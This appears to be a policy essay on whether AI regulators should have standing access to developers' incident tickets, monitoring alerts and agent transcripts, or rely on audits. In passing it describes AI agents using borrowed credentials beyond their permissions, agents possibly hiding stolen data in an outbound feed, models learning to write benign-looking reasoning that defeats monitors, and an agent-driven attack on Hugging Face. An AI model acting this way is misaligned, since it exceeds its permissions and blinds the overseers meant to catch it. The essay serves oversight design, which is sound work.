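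Logging a regulator's queries helps catch stolen accounts and dishonest insiders. If an official who normally opens 50 tickets a day opens 3,000 at night, the system can lock the account. But a developer that reads the log also learns what the regulator suspects. The European Commission can avoid this problem in model evaluations by having logging switched off. As a compromise, an independent custodian could hold the log and alert the developer only when the pattern of queries looks like theft.

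Cleared staff are people whose backgrounds the government has checked for debts, foreign ties and other signs that someone could pressure or bribe them. The check makes a dishonest insider less likely but doesn't protect against stolen accounts. Requiring it also shrinks an already small pool of specialists, since some good candidates would fail and others wouldn't wait months for the result.

Secure computation returns an answer without showing the underlying data. The regulator sends an agreed program to a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The program might report that 14 alerts in March involved an agent using someone else's password, and that only nine of them had a matching ticket. The regulator learns that five cases need attention without reading any of them. However, the regulator has to think of the question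 first, and a correct count will still mislead if the records are incomplete. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves require all the parties to be online at once, and that privacy-preserving tools need to become more efficient before they work reliably at scale.

Time-limited elevation gives an official deeper access that expires automatically after a short period. For example, an official could read alert summaries every day and open the full transcript of one agent for 48 hours. An attacker who stole the account on an ordinary day would see only the summaries. The drawback is delay, which matters when an attack takes less than 13 hours, as it did at Hugging Face. If the developer had to approve each request, it could also stall an official who was getting close to a problem. It would be better for a senior official at the regulator to approve requests within minutes and for the developer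 to receive a notice.

### Can an outside reader improve security?

Supporters of access can reply that outsiders find weaknesses a company has missed, and there is some evidence for this. METR's *Updates* describe a three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems in March 2026, in which one METR employee found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood found weaknesses at OpenAI in a pilot of similar length. Outsiders also spotted the faults at METR and the OCC.

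But these outsiders were mostly specialists looking for security flaws or monitoring for attacks, and a regulator's staff are unlikely to find many new flaws by reading incident tickets. The tests at Anthropic and OpenAI also took only three weeks each. They are better evidence for regular, short tests by experts than for a permanent connection to the records.

Standing access could help more with weaknesses the company already knows about. An official who sees that a serious vulnerability has been open for 90 days can ask why, while an annual auditor might arrive too late. The official can also question a decision to dismiss a warning. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Nobody has measured whether benefits like these outweigh the added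 risk of a leak. The benefits would depend heavily on whether the regulator followed up, which bank supervisors often failed to do.

### If the attacker is a state

A foreign intelligence service can wait years, recruit or threaten an official, and attack the developer and the regulator at the same time. Governments already face such attacks. Robertson and colleagues note that the US Treasury revealed in December 2024 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had entered its network through an outside supplier. Criminals may be catching up, since the attackers who targeted METR in May used AI agents heavily to search for vulnerabilities.

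Several of the safeguards are weaker against this kind of attacker. Someone who secretly controls an official's laptop can record whatever appears on the screen, so a read-only view doesn't help, and the query log shows only normal work. A regulator should therefore assume that intruders are in its network. It could receive counts and hashes there, and read raw transcripts and current security findings only on isolated machines at the developer.

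A live feed also needs a path out of the developer's network. Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and a feed from those clusters would be an exception that attackers, or the company's own AI agents, might exploit. Hardware that only lets data out would stop attackers from getting in through the connection, but it wouldn't stop an agent from hiding stolen data in the feed. The developer could reduce that risk by sending only short entries in a fixed format, but officials often need free text to understand an alert.

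If a state can break into the developer directly, giving a regulator access adds less risk, because the attacker can already get the records. A regulator that held records from every major developer could still be the more attractive target. Keeping the records at the developers would make the regulator much less attractive and still allow standing access, since officials could go to a secure room every morning. However, they wouldn't see the March alert at 2:01 unless the regulator staffed the room overnight.

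## How do trade secrets, rivalry and fear of liability change the answer?

Trade secrets are a good reason to limit what a regulator publishes, but a much weaker reason to stop it from reading the records. Fear of liability is harder to deal with, because staff who expect a hostile reader may stop writing things down. Audit access gives them almost as much reason to stop as standing access does, since an audit can reach old records. Rivalry mainly hurts a developer that opens its records alone, and matters much less if every developer has to open them.

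### What a rival could learn

Frontier developers work on similar problems and hire from the same small pool of researchers, so a training method that took one of them months to find could save another a lot of time. Someone who reads a developer's records can remember such a method without copying anything. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally pass on tacit knowledge. For example, an official who has watched one developer abandon an approach might ask the next why it is still trying it, and the question alone would be valuable to that developer.

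In 2014, a New York Fed employee deliberately leaked confidential documents to a former colleague, an ex-examiner who was working as a banker at Goldman Sachs. The documents concerned a bank that Goldman was advising. Goldman reported the leak and fired the banker. Both men pleaded guilty to crimes, and Goldman paid $50 million to New York State and $36 million to the Federal Reserve. Those are serious penalties, but one case can't show how often officials leak without getting caught.

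Developers already take precautions with the evaluators they invite. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other firms, and that a barrier separates METR's team from the rest of METR. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

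A regulator couldn't promise to work with only one developer. It could assign each official to a single company, but it would then lose some of the benefit of comparing companies.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In October 2026, Reuters, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". One source said the measures under discussion included having company employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time.

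Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

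These replies are consistent with much of what the sources described. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and OpenAI could greatly change a report through redactions without approving its full text. Anthropic's position had reportedly softened by 8 October, and a week later it announced that it would have no veto over METR's findings.

The two proposed measures would protect secrets but weaken the evaluation somewhat. An engineer is less likely to criticise a manager's decision while a company observer listens, and Reuters notes that METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. Banning evaluators from working elsewhere would shrink an already small supply of them and make each one more dependent on a single developer.

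Publication restrictions can also cover the systems the public knows least about. According to thezvi, Transluce's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### When a secret is also evidence of risk

The dispute is hard to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence that a system is dangerous. Suppose a developer discovers that a model trains faster when it is rewarded partly for how its chain of thought reads. Rivals would like to know the method. But a model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless, which would make the developer's monitoring less reliable. An evaluator who can't mention the method can tell the public that the monitoring is weaker than it seems, but not why.

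Evaluators want access to this kind of information. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that independent experiments would ideally involve access comparable to an employee's, including to training code and the company's simulation tools.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop AI from speeding up Anthropic's research even further. That analysis would help a rival decide what to work on, but it also matters for judging how quickly the risks could grow.

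In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could also show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. The second reason is a legitimate safety concern, but it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, so outsiders can't tell which reason lay behind a given redaction.

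Both of McCandlish's reasons are objections to publishing the evidence, not to giving it to a regulator that can keep it confidential. Kolt and colleagues propose a similar division, in which only governments would receive details of architecture, computing power and training methods, while information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers that contribute information of their own. They concede that the categories overlap, since a new technique for aligning a model is both a capability and a safeguard.

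A regulator that has read the full record could also decide whether each redaction is justified, which would be better than leaving the decision to the developer. Judges do something similar when they read a disputed document in private before ruling on whether the other side may see it.

### What confidentiality law allows

Most confidentiality law assumes that regulators will read secrets and restricts what they do afterwards.

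| Rule | What it protects | What officials may still do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information | Issue warnings, and share information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |
| US Trade Secrets Act | Trade secrets that federal employees learn in their work | Disclose what another law authorises them to disclose |
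| US Freedom of Information Act, exemption 4 | Commercial information that a company keeps private | Read and use the information while refusing public requests for it |
| US rules on confidential bank supervision | Examination findings, ratings and related correspondence | Publish formal enforcement orders |

Article 78 also requires officials to request only strictly necessary data and to delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion limits how much could leak, but a regulator that has deleted last year's tickets can't easily notice that this year's failure is a repeat. The provision for warnings could help in a case like the Australian one.

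Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses secrets without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The act does not cover state employees. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from the state's public records law. In 2019, the Supreme Court made exemption 4 of the federal Freedom of Information Act easier to use by ruling that a company need not show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. An AI developer's incident tickets would probably qualify for that exemption.

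Bank supervision is even more secretive. Supervisors treat their findings as government property, and a bank generally can't reveal them without permission. This protects banks, because news of a bad rating could cause a run. But it also meant that depositors at Silicon Valley Bank didn't know about its 31 open findings, and the public couldn't ask why supervisors had been so slow to act on them. AI developers don't have depositors who could start a run, so the case for that much secrecy is weaker.

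If an American regulator wanted to publish a developer's secrets, the leading case would be *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the EPA health and safety data to get its pesticides approved, and later objected when a new law let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without compensation, and that the outcome depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted the data. The law did so from 1972 to 1978, so disclosing trade secrets submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted before or after that period, because it had no such guarantee.

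An AI law could therefore state in advance which findings the regulator may publish, which would weaken the claims of developers that submitted records afterwards. But advance notice may not always be enough. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to submit each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them, even though the companies knew the terms in advance. Monsanto, by contrast, had received permission to sell pesticides in return for its data. A developer that uses a model only internally may not be asking the government for anything, which would strengthen its claim.

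Even if a developer won, it would usually get compensation, not an order blocking publication. *Monsanto* also concerned disclosure and the use of data to help competitors, so it gives little support to a claim that a regulator takes a company's property merely by reading its alerts in confidence.

### Would staff write less?

After an accident, a lawyer can use an engineer's warning to show that the company knew about the danger and carried on. According to ITPro, California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI has an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and internal messages are an obvious place to look for proof. The state's figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, which could not have provided one if it had never counted its incidents.

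Staff who fear this can write vaguely, discuss problems by phone or copy in a lawyer. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into an email doesn't by itself make the email privileged. A company can still use privilege claims to delay access for months. Involving in-house lawyers works less well in Europe, at least in competition cases, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that communications with them are not privileged in the Commission's investigations.

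Google's conduct shows that the concern is realistic. In 2024, the judge who found that Google had illegally monopolised online search criticised how far it had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail for regulators and litigants. Google had taught staff to avoid terms such as "market share", and for years its internal chats disappeared after 24 hours by default. No regulator had standing access to those chats, but Google was worried that someone would demand them later.

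The clearest sign of fear at AI developers so far is employees' fear of their employer. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account. Boise State Public Radio reports that under OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo, assessors contacted by an employee who is not on the approved list must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

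Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that in 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such disclosures. But executives have reason to worry that staff could release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. A private channel to a regulator bound to confidentiality would address both concerns better than a leak to the press.

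Nuclear power provides some evidence that people keep writing problems down when a regulator has standing access. Resident inspectors can read a plant's problem reports every day, and a typical plant still produces several hundred a month. Federal rules forbid retaliation against workers who raise safety concerns, and the NRC usually doesn't formally cite a plant for a minor violation that the plant records and fixes. But the number of reports doesn't show how frank they are. At Davis-Besse, staff wrote that they had cleaned the reactor's lid, though it still had deposits on it.

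This problem mainly affects what people write. An AI agent's transcript won't become vaguer just because an official may read it, but the developer could decide to log less.

### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA. Airlines and regulators concluded they needed a way to collect reports of near misses, and that pilots wouldn't report their own mistakes if they expected punishment.

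The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) is one result. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, can report it. A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the pilots' union decides by consensus whether to accept the report. If the committee accepts it, the FAA generally does not punish the pilot, though the pilot may need extra training. The protection does not cover crimes, drug or alcohol use, falsification or deliberate disregard for safety.

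Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) uses data from the aircraft instead. Software checks recordings of ordinary flights for signs of danger, such as an approach that is too fast. The airline removes information that identifies the crew and gives the FAA overall trends. The FAA has bound itself not to use the data for enforcement, except against criminal or deliberate acts. For both programmes, a regulation, 14 CFR Part 193, also lets the FAA promise not to release what it receives, except for purposes such as criminal investigations and urgent safety problems.

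These programmes have given airlines and the FAA reports they would probably never have seen otherwise. It is much harder to say how many accidents the programmes have prevented. Fatal airline accidents in the United States became far rarer as they spread, but aircraft, warning systems and training were improving too. In 2009, the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA for not analysing ASAP reports for national trends and for vague guidance that left the programme open to abuse. The FAA has since expanded a system that combines safety data from many airlines.

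Pilots seem to care about protection from discipline. ASAP lapsed for American Airlines pilots in 2008 because the company and the union could not agree on that protection, and they restored the program the following year.

Protecting companies that disclose violations can let the violations continue. In 2007, Southwest Airlines used a related programme for companies to disclose that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor let the airline keep flying the planes for several more days, and the FAA fined it only after two of the agency's own inspectors complained. Unlike pilots, who rarely profit from the mistakes they report, companies may profit from delaying a repair or letting a test run continue.

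An AI version could therefore protect the engineer who closed the March alert and later admitted the mistake, but not a company that knowingly left the problem unfixed. It would also need a rule on private lawsuits. Part 193 restricts what the FAA releases, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering an airline to hand over reports. In 1997 a federal court recognised a limited privilege for ASAP material, but in 2008 another refused to.

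Congress has solved part of this problem for banks by letting them give privileged documents to their supervisors and still withhold them from everyone else. No equivalent law covers AI developers, and most federal appeals courts hold that once a company shows privileged documents to one agency, it can no longer withhold them from private plaintiffs.

### Would audit access avoid the problem?

Audit access would help only a little. An engineer who writes a blunt message today doesn't know whether an auditor will ask for it in September. In the invented example, auditors sample 200 of about 24,000 alerts from six months, or 0.8%, and a regulator with standing access reads 480, or 2%. An engineer can reasonably expect to escape notice under either arrangement. But after a serious accident, investigators will search for every relevant message, and Google's staff behaved as they did because of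 that kind of search.

Standing access may still inhibit ongoing discussions more than audit access does. Engineers arguing about whether to stop a test might hold back if an official could read their first guesses and call an hour later. An auditor who reads the argument after it has ended also knows the outcome, so a wrong guess that had no consequences looks less alarming.

How regulators or auditors may use a record probably matters more than when they read it. Staff could still write frankly under standing access if the regulator protected people who made honest mistakes, but they would soon stop writing most awkward emails if an annual auditor passed every one to prosecutors. A duty to record certain events, such as any decision to let a flagged agent keep running, would also make it riskier for staff to leave those events out than to write them down.

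### Competition between developers

A few million dollars a year for continuous oversight is a minor cost for OpenAI but could be a heavy burden for a start-up. Applying the access duty only to developers above a certain size, as California does with its stricter rules, avoids most of this problem.

A developer can gain an advantage by refusing access, because it avoids the expense, keeps its methods secret and has no critical reports for customers to read. In theory, customers who know that a developer refused should assume the worst about it, but a silent exit like the one METR offered would keep them from knowing.

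Developers might want a common rule even if none of them would volunteer. Suppose there are five developers, and that opening its records costs a developer $20 million in staff time and leaked ideas. Suppose also that each developer that opens makes an industry-wide disaster less likely, which is worth $8 million to each of the five. A developer that opens alone loses $12 million. If all five open, each gains $20 million (5 × $8 million − $20 million). But a developer that refused while the other four opened would gain $32 million, so each has a reason to refuse unless a law binds them all.

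The law would have to cover every serious competitor. The European Commission's requests went to Chinese firms too, but a developer that doesn't sell in Europe could stay out of its reach. Audits triggered by incidents also put more of the burden on companies that report incidents. Standing access to the same records at every developer would avoid this.

Share offerings add to what developers have to lose. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic has filed its S-1, the document a company must submit before selling shares to the public. News that a regulator had found a serious fault could change the share price, so an official with standing access might know something worth millions before investors do. In 2024, a manager who supervised banks at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond pleaded guilty to insider trading after using confidential supervisory information to make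 about $770,000. An AI regulator could ban its staff from owning or trading shares in developers and their main suppliers. Audits would give fewer officials this knowledge, but in bursts, and news that an unscheduled audit had begun could itself move the price.

An offering also increases the fear of liability. If a prospectus describes a developer's controls as effective while its incident tickets show otherwise, investors who lose money can sue. That gives the company more reason to fix the controls, but also to keep its tickets vague.

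Competition also makes voluntary promises less reliable. Thezvi reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, one of its critics. One complaint is that the company dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. A developer that unilaterally gave regulators access could similarly withdraw it once a rival pulled ahead. If access were compulsory, the developer couldn't withdraw it and would know that its rivals couldn't either.

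Developers may therefore be more willing to accept a common rule than to open their records alone, but they will also try to influence what the rule requires. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and thezvi doubted that passing it was clearly better than passing nothing.

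## Which records suit standing access, and which suit audits?

A regulator has good reason to want standing access to incident tickets, monitoring alerts and current risk assessments. It can leave agent transcripts and detailed security findings for audits and inspections, and it rarely needs model weights. This division is based on five criteria. The arrangement is worth the expense only if an official who reads a worrying ticket can get a test paused within days.

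### Five tests

Standing access helps most with failures that cause harm at a medium speed. If a failure takes years to do damage, an annual audit will come in time. If it takes hours, officials probably can't react even if they are reading the alerts. If a regulator needs three days to read an alert, question the developer and issue an order, standing access has an advantage over annual audits for failures that give between three days and about a year of warning. OpenAI's records contained warning signs 14 days before the attack on Hugging Face, which took less than 13 hours.

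Early knowledge is also worth much less to a regulator that can't pause a test, apart from the chance to warn possible victims.

A record's sensitivity and size mostly affect how officials should read it. They can read sensitive records at the developer's premises and search large ones with software. But agent transcripts are so sensitive and so long that reading them continuously would be a poor use of staff, especially as officials can already use alerts and tickets to find the ones worth opening. Having AI read the transcripts only partly solves this, given how unreliable AI readers were in the Hugging Face investigation.

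Finally, a developer or an intruder might alter or delete a record before an audit. A retention rule and a daily cryptographic hash solve most of this problem without anyone reading the records, so it is a weaker argument for standing access than it seems.

| Record | Access | Where officials read it | Trigger for going deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident tickets | Standing | Regulator's office, through a read-only view | Two tickets about the same fault, or any fault that took a system offline |
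| Monitoring alerts | Standing, with screening software | The software runs at the developer, and officials see its selection in the read-only view | A serious alert that staff closed without a ticket, or a sudden drop in alerts |
| Evaluation results | Standing for scores, audit for transcripts of dangerous-capability tests | Scores at the regulator's office, transcripts at the developer | A score near a danger threshold, or a bad score missing from the published summary |
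| Agent transcripts | Audit, or 48-hour access to one agent | On the developer's systems | An alert or ticket about the agent, or random selection |
| Risk assessments | Standing for the current version, annual audit of the evidence | Regulator's office, with the evidence at the developer | An alert, ticket or score that contradicts the assessment |
| Security findings | Standing for the number and age of open weaknesses, audit for details | Counts at the regulator's office, details on an isolated machine at the developer | A serious weakness still open after 90 days |
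| Model weights | No routine access; tests through an interface during an evaluation | Weights stay on the developer's servers | A question that officials can't answer through the interface |

Officials need standing access to the current risk assessment so that they can notice when an alert contradicts it, even though risk assessments change slowly and would normally suit annual audits. Audits can then examine the evidence behind the assessment. Apollo Research proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, and auditors could do the same with a claim that agents have never attempted unauthorised access.

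Brundage and colleagues make a similar division based on how fast each subject changes. They suggest annual or twice-yearly reviews of governance and safety culture, reviews triggered by events such as training runs and releases, and automated monitoring of settings and model behaviour. They also want an audit's conclusion to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, for example because the developer has changed the model or relaxed a filter.

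GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* favours more continuous access than the table sets out. It recommends that developers start with continuous assessments of how they monitor internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. This recommendation is for invited evaluators, who publish reports at least quarterly. Officials should have less day-to-day access to developers' security controls, because the regulator could be breached.

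### From an alert to an inspection

Suppose a law gives a regulator the access shown in the table and the power to pause a developer's test for up to 72 hours. The hypothetical alert of 3 March, in which an agent tried another team's password, might then lead to an inspection as follows.

1. At 2 a.m. the screening software selects the alert, because officials have told it to select any alert about borrowed credentials.
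2. At 2:20 the regulator's duty officer reads it and decides that one attempt doesn't justify waking anyone.
3. At 9:30 an analyst sees that the engineer has closed the alert without opening a ticket. The analyst doesn't need permission to look further, and finds two similar alerts from that week. The developer's safety contact says on the phone that the mistake was harmless.
4. At 11 a.m. the analyst's team leader approves 48 hours' access to the agent's transcript, and the developer receives a notice. The transcript shows that the agent tried eleven passwords and that one of them worked.
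5. At 3 p.m. the team leader asks the developer to pause all agents with the same permissions. The developer decides whether to agree. If it refuses, only the regulator's director can order a pause, and only a judge can extend it beyond 72 hours.
6. The next morning the director opens a focused inspection of how agents used credentials between 1 February and 3 March. Five inspectors have three weeks to read the relevant transcripts and interview the engineer, and then their access closes.

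If the transcript had shown only a mistyped password, the analyst would have closed the case by lunchtime and recorded why for whoever read the next such alert. Actions that intrude more on the company need approval from someone more senior. GovAI also wants clear escalation mechanisms for embedded assessments, but an invited evaluator could only ask for a pause.

### Who should read the records?

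In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that public officials should read the records and act on them. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff. They could respond with measures ranging from informal advice to delaying a release or revoking a licence. A more intensive version would give each developer its own permanent team, which would combine light daily monitoring with occasional deep reviews. The team would not have to work on site.

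This proposal is the strongest on the power to act, and a licensing system could also help to justify standing access under the US Constitution. But supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank also had a lot of discretion, and they delayed acting. Wills acknowledges that officials could also act arbitrarily, that companies may not know how to comply, and that the scope of supervision may grow. The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, limits supervision to cases where no other form of regulation can achieve the objective, and Wills argues that frontier AI is such a case. That seems right for alerts and tickets, but an annual audit could check most governance documents.

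Another proposal is for the US government to press developers to admit private evaluators, who would read logs and staff messages and call an official if they saw something dangerous. This could start quickly, because groups such as METR already know the companies, and it would keep political officials out of private offices. But the official would need to understand the danger and have some way to stop it, and an arrangement based on informal pressure might not survive a change of administration. The Fourth Amendment might also still apply. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, although it upheld the tests.

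Under the assurance levels described by Brundage and colleagues, private auditors at the second level can catch careless practices and cherry-picked test results but would miss hidden training runs and problems in areas they didn't sample. Only auditors at the third level, where the work lasts for years, would catch most deliberate concealment. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this level might be feasible by early 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommended the first level as a minimum and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

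Private verifiers could instead work under a government licence. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a market in which the government sets safety outcomes, licensed organisations check whether AI systems meet them, and developers choose whether to take part. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes protecting participating developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection is of little use for a system without customers, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it gives developers little reason to open their records on internal deployment.

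AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises a different objection, that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, which would make insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors supports the objection but suggests a smaller remedy, having a public body assign and pay the verifiers. Insurers pay only up to the policy's limit, so they have little financial reason to prevent losses above that. Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it. The pilot may produce some evidence on how lenient verifiers are.

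*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes that every frontier developer be required to join a private body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and a government agency would approve the rules and could enforce them itself. The body's examiners would audit developers throughout a model's life, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. Disputed findings would go through a settlement process and, if necessary, a formal decision, which developers could appeal to the board, the agency and a federal court. This process is fair to developers but far too slow for the March alert, so the agency would need a separate emergency power.

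Standing access and audits can be combined. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares how nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft safety and nuclear cybersecurity, divide the work. It concludes that public bodies should be directly involved in the most sensitive model tests, while private firms under public oversight could audit governance and security. The paper doesn't assess how well each division of work performs, so it offers only modest support for a combined approach. Still, a sensible version for AI would have officials read tickets and alerts, because officials can order a pause, and have the regulator assign private auditors to review governance each year.

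### Staff and cost

The following estimate is for five developers with 4,000 alerts a month each. It assumes that each member of staff has 1,500 useful hours a year. For each developer, officials spend 250 hours a month on reading and follow-up:

- 40 hours on 80 screened alerts
- 50 hours on 200 incident tickets
- 40 hours on questions to the company
- 60 hours on two agent transcripts
- 60 hours on risk assessments, system changes and meetings

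That is two full-time jobs per developer. An annual audit takes eight people ten weeks, and a focused inspection takes five people three weeks. Each developer has one focused inspection a year under audits alone and two under standing access, because alerts will prompt more of them.

| Staff needed | Audits only | Audits and standing access |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and follow-up | 0 | 10 |
| One duty officer at all hours | 0 | 6 |
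| Focused inspections | 2 | 4 |
| Annual audits | 10 | 10 |
| Engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | **20** | **50** |
| Yearly cost at $300,000 per person | $6 million | $15 million |
| Yearly cost at $1 million per person | $20 million | $50 million |

The higher rate is Thomas's benchmark for a good AI engineer, so applying it to everyone overstates the cost. Computing would add another $4 million a year if all ten focused inspections used as much as METR's Hugging Face investigation.

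The total depends heavily on the screening software. If staff spent half an hour on every alert, reviewing alerts alone would take 80 people. The allowance for audits may also be too small. Apollo's team will spend two person-years at OpenAI studying whether the company's models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether its safeguards would detect this. At that rate, the ten auditors in the table could cover about one such subject per developer each year.

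Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in the US or EU might need hundreds of staff. They scaled the staffing of other regulators to the size of the AI industry, a method they call simplistic. Their figure also allows for officials who run demanding model tests, with up to a dozen auditors on a single threat. A regulator that also ran such tests would need far more than 50 people.

Even 50 specialists would be hard to find. Thomas argues that Congress doesn't let civil servants earn $1 million, but that an industry-funded private body could pay that much. Wills thinks agencies can attract people by offering public service and real authority. That will work for some specialists, but a regulator would probably also need to borrow others for particular inspections. Many specialists own shares in AI developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares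 in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclosed them.

Developers could pay for all this through a compulsory fee, which would be $10 million each at the higher rate. Thomas prefers a levy on companies that supply computing power, because they would pass it on to all their customers and no single developer would have much leverage over the budget. But universities and small firms would then help pay for oversight of systems they didn't build. A developer fee set by law avoids this, and it gives developers little leverage as long as they can't withhold it.

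If the law covered 20 developers instead of five, the regulator would need about 120 people, even if one duty officer and 20 support staff were still enough. Keeping standing access for the few most advanced developers and auditing the rest would be more practical. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses, which would also suit records that concern a whole company. Thomas would start with developers of models trained on at least 10²⁶ operations and let the supervising agency change the threshold, because the industry body's existing members would have an interest in setting it to their own advantage.

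Standing access does not have to be permanent. Stein and colleagues suggest that once officials understand the risks and have standard tests for them, they may need company information only when they suspect a problem. Legislators could therefore make standing access expire after five years unless they vote to renew it.

### Audits only, or both?

Supporters of audits alone can argue that a government could get most of the benefit of standing access by making developers keep their records for years, hash them daily and admit inspectors at short notice. In the estimate above, this costs less than half as much as standing access. It also opens no permanent path into the developers' networks. Each audit has a written scope, which the company can challenge and outsiders can use to judge the auditors' work. A government that can read a company's internal discussions on any day could use them to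 put pressure on a firm it dislikes. Standing access might also achieve little, since regulators who had it still missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse and JPMorgan's growing portfolio.

Supporters of standing access can reply that audits depend on someone knowing what to ask and when. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A rule requiring developers to pause when they can't explain an alert might not have helped either, since OpenAI's staff thought they had explained the 27 June alert. Officials who read one company's tickets for a year also learn what is normal there. Most ways of hiding things from these officials, such as talking instead of writing, work at least as well against an annual auditor.

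A rough calculation shows which facts matter most. Suppose the covered developers have N serious failures a year that audits would not catch in time. A share w of these gives enough warning, officials recognise the warning with probability r, and they then stop the failure in time with probability a. The number of failures that standing access prevents each year is:

N × w × r × a

If there are four failures a year and each of the other variables is one half, standing access prevents one failure every two years. The 30 extra staff cost up to $30 million a year, so the access pays for itself if a typical failure would do more than $60 million of damage. If officials have no power to pause a test and *a* falls to 0.05, the break-even figure rises to $600 million. Both figures leave out the harm from any leaks.

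Nobody knows these values yet, but investigators could estimate two of them from existing records. To estimate w, they could check whether an alert or ticket appeared at least three days before each harmful or nearly harmful incident that OpenAI disclosed to California. To estimate r, they could mix those warnings with ordinary alerts and ask officials who didn't know the outcomes to pick out the dangerous ones. The value of a depends mostly on whether legislators give the regulator the power to pause tests, and on how quickly the regulator is willing to use it.
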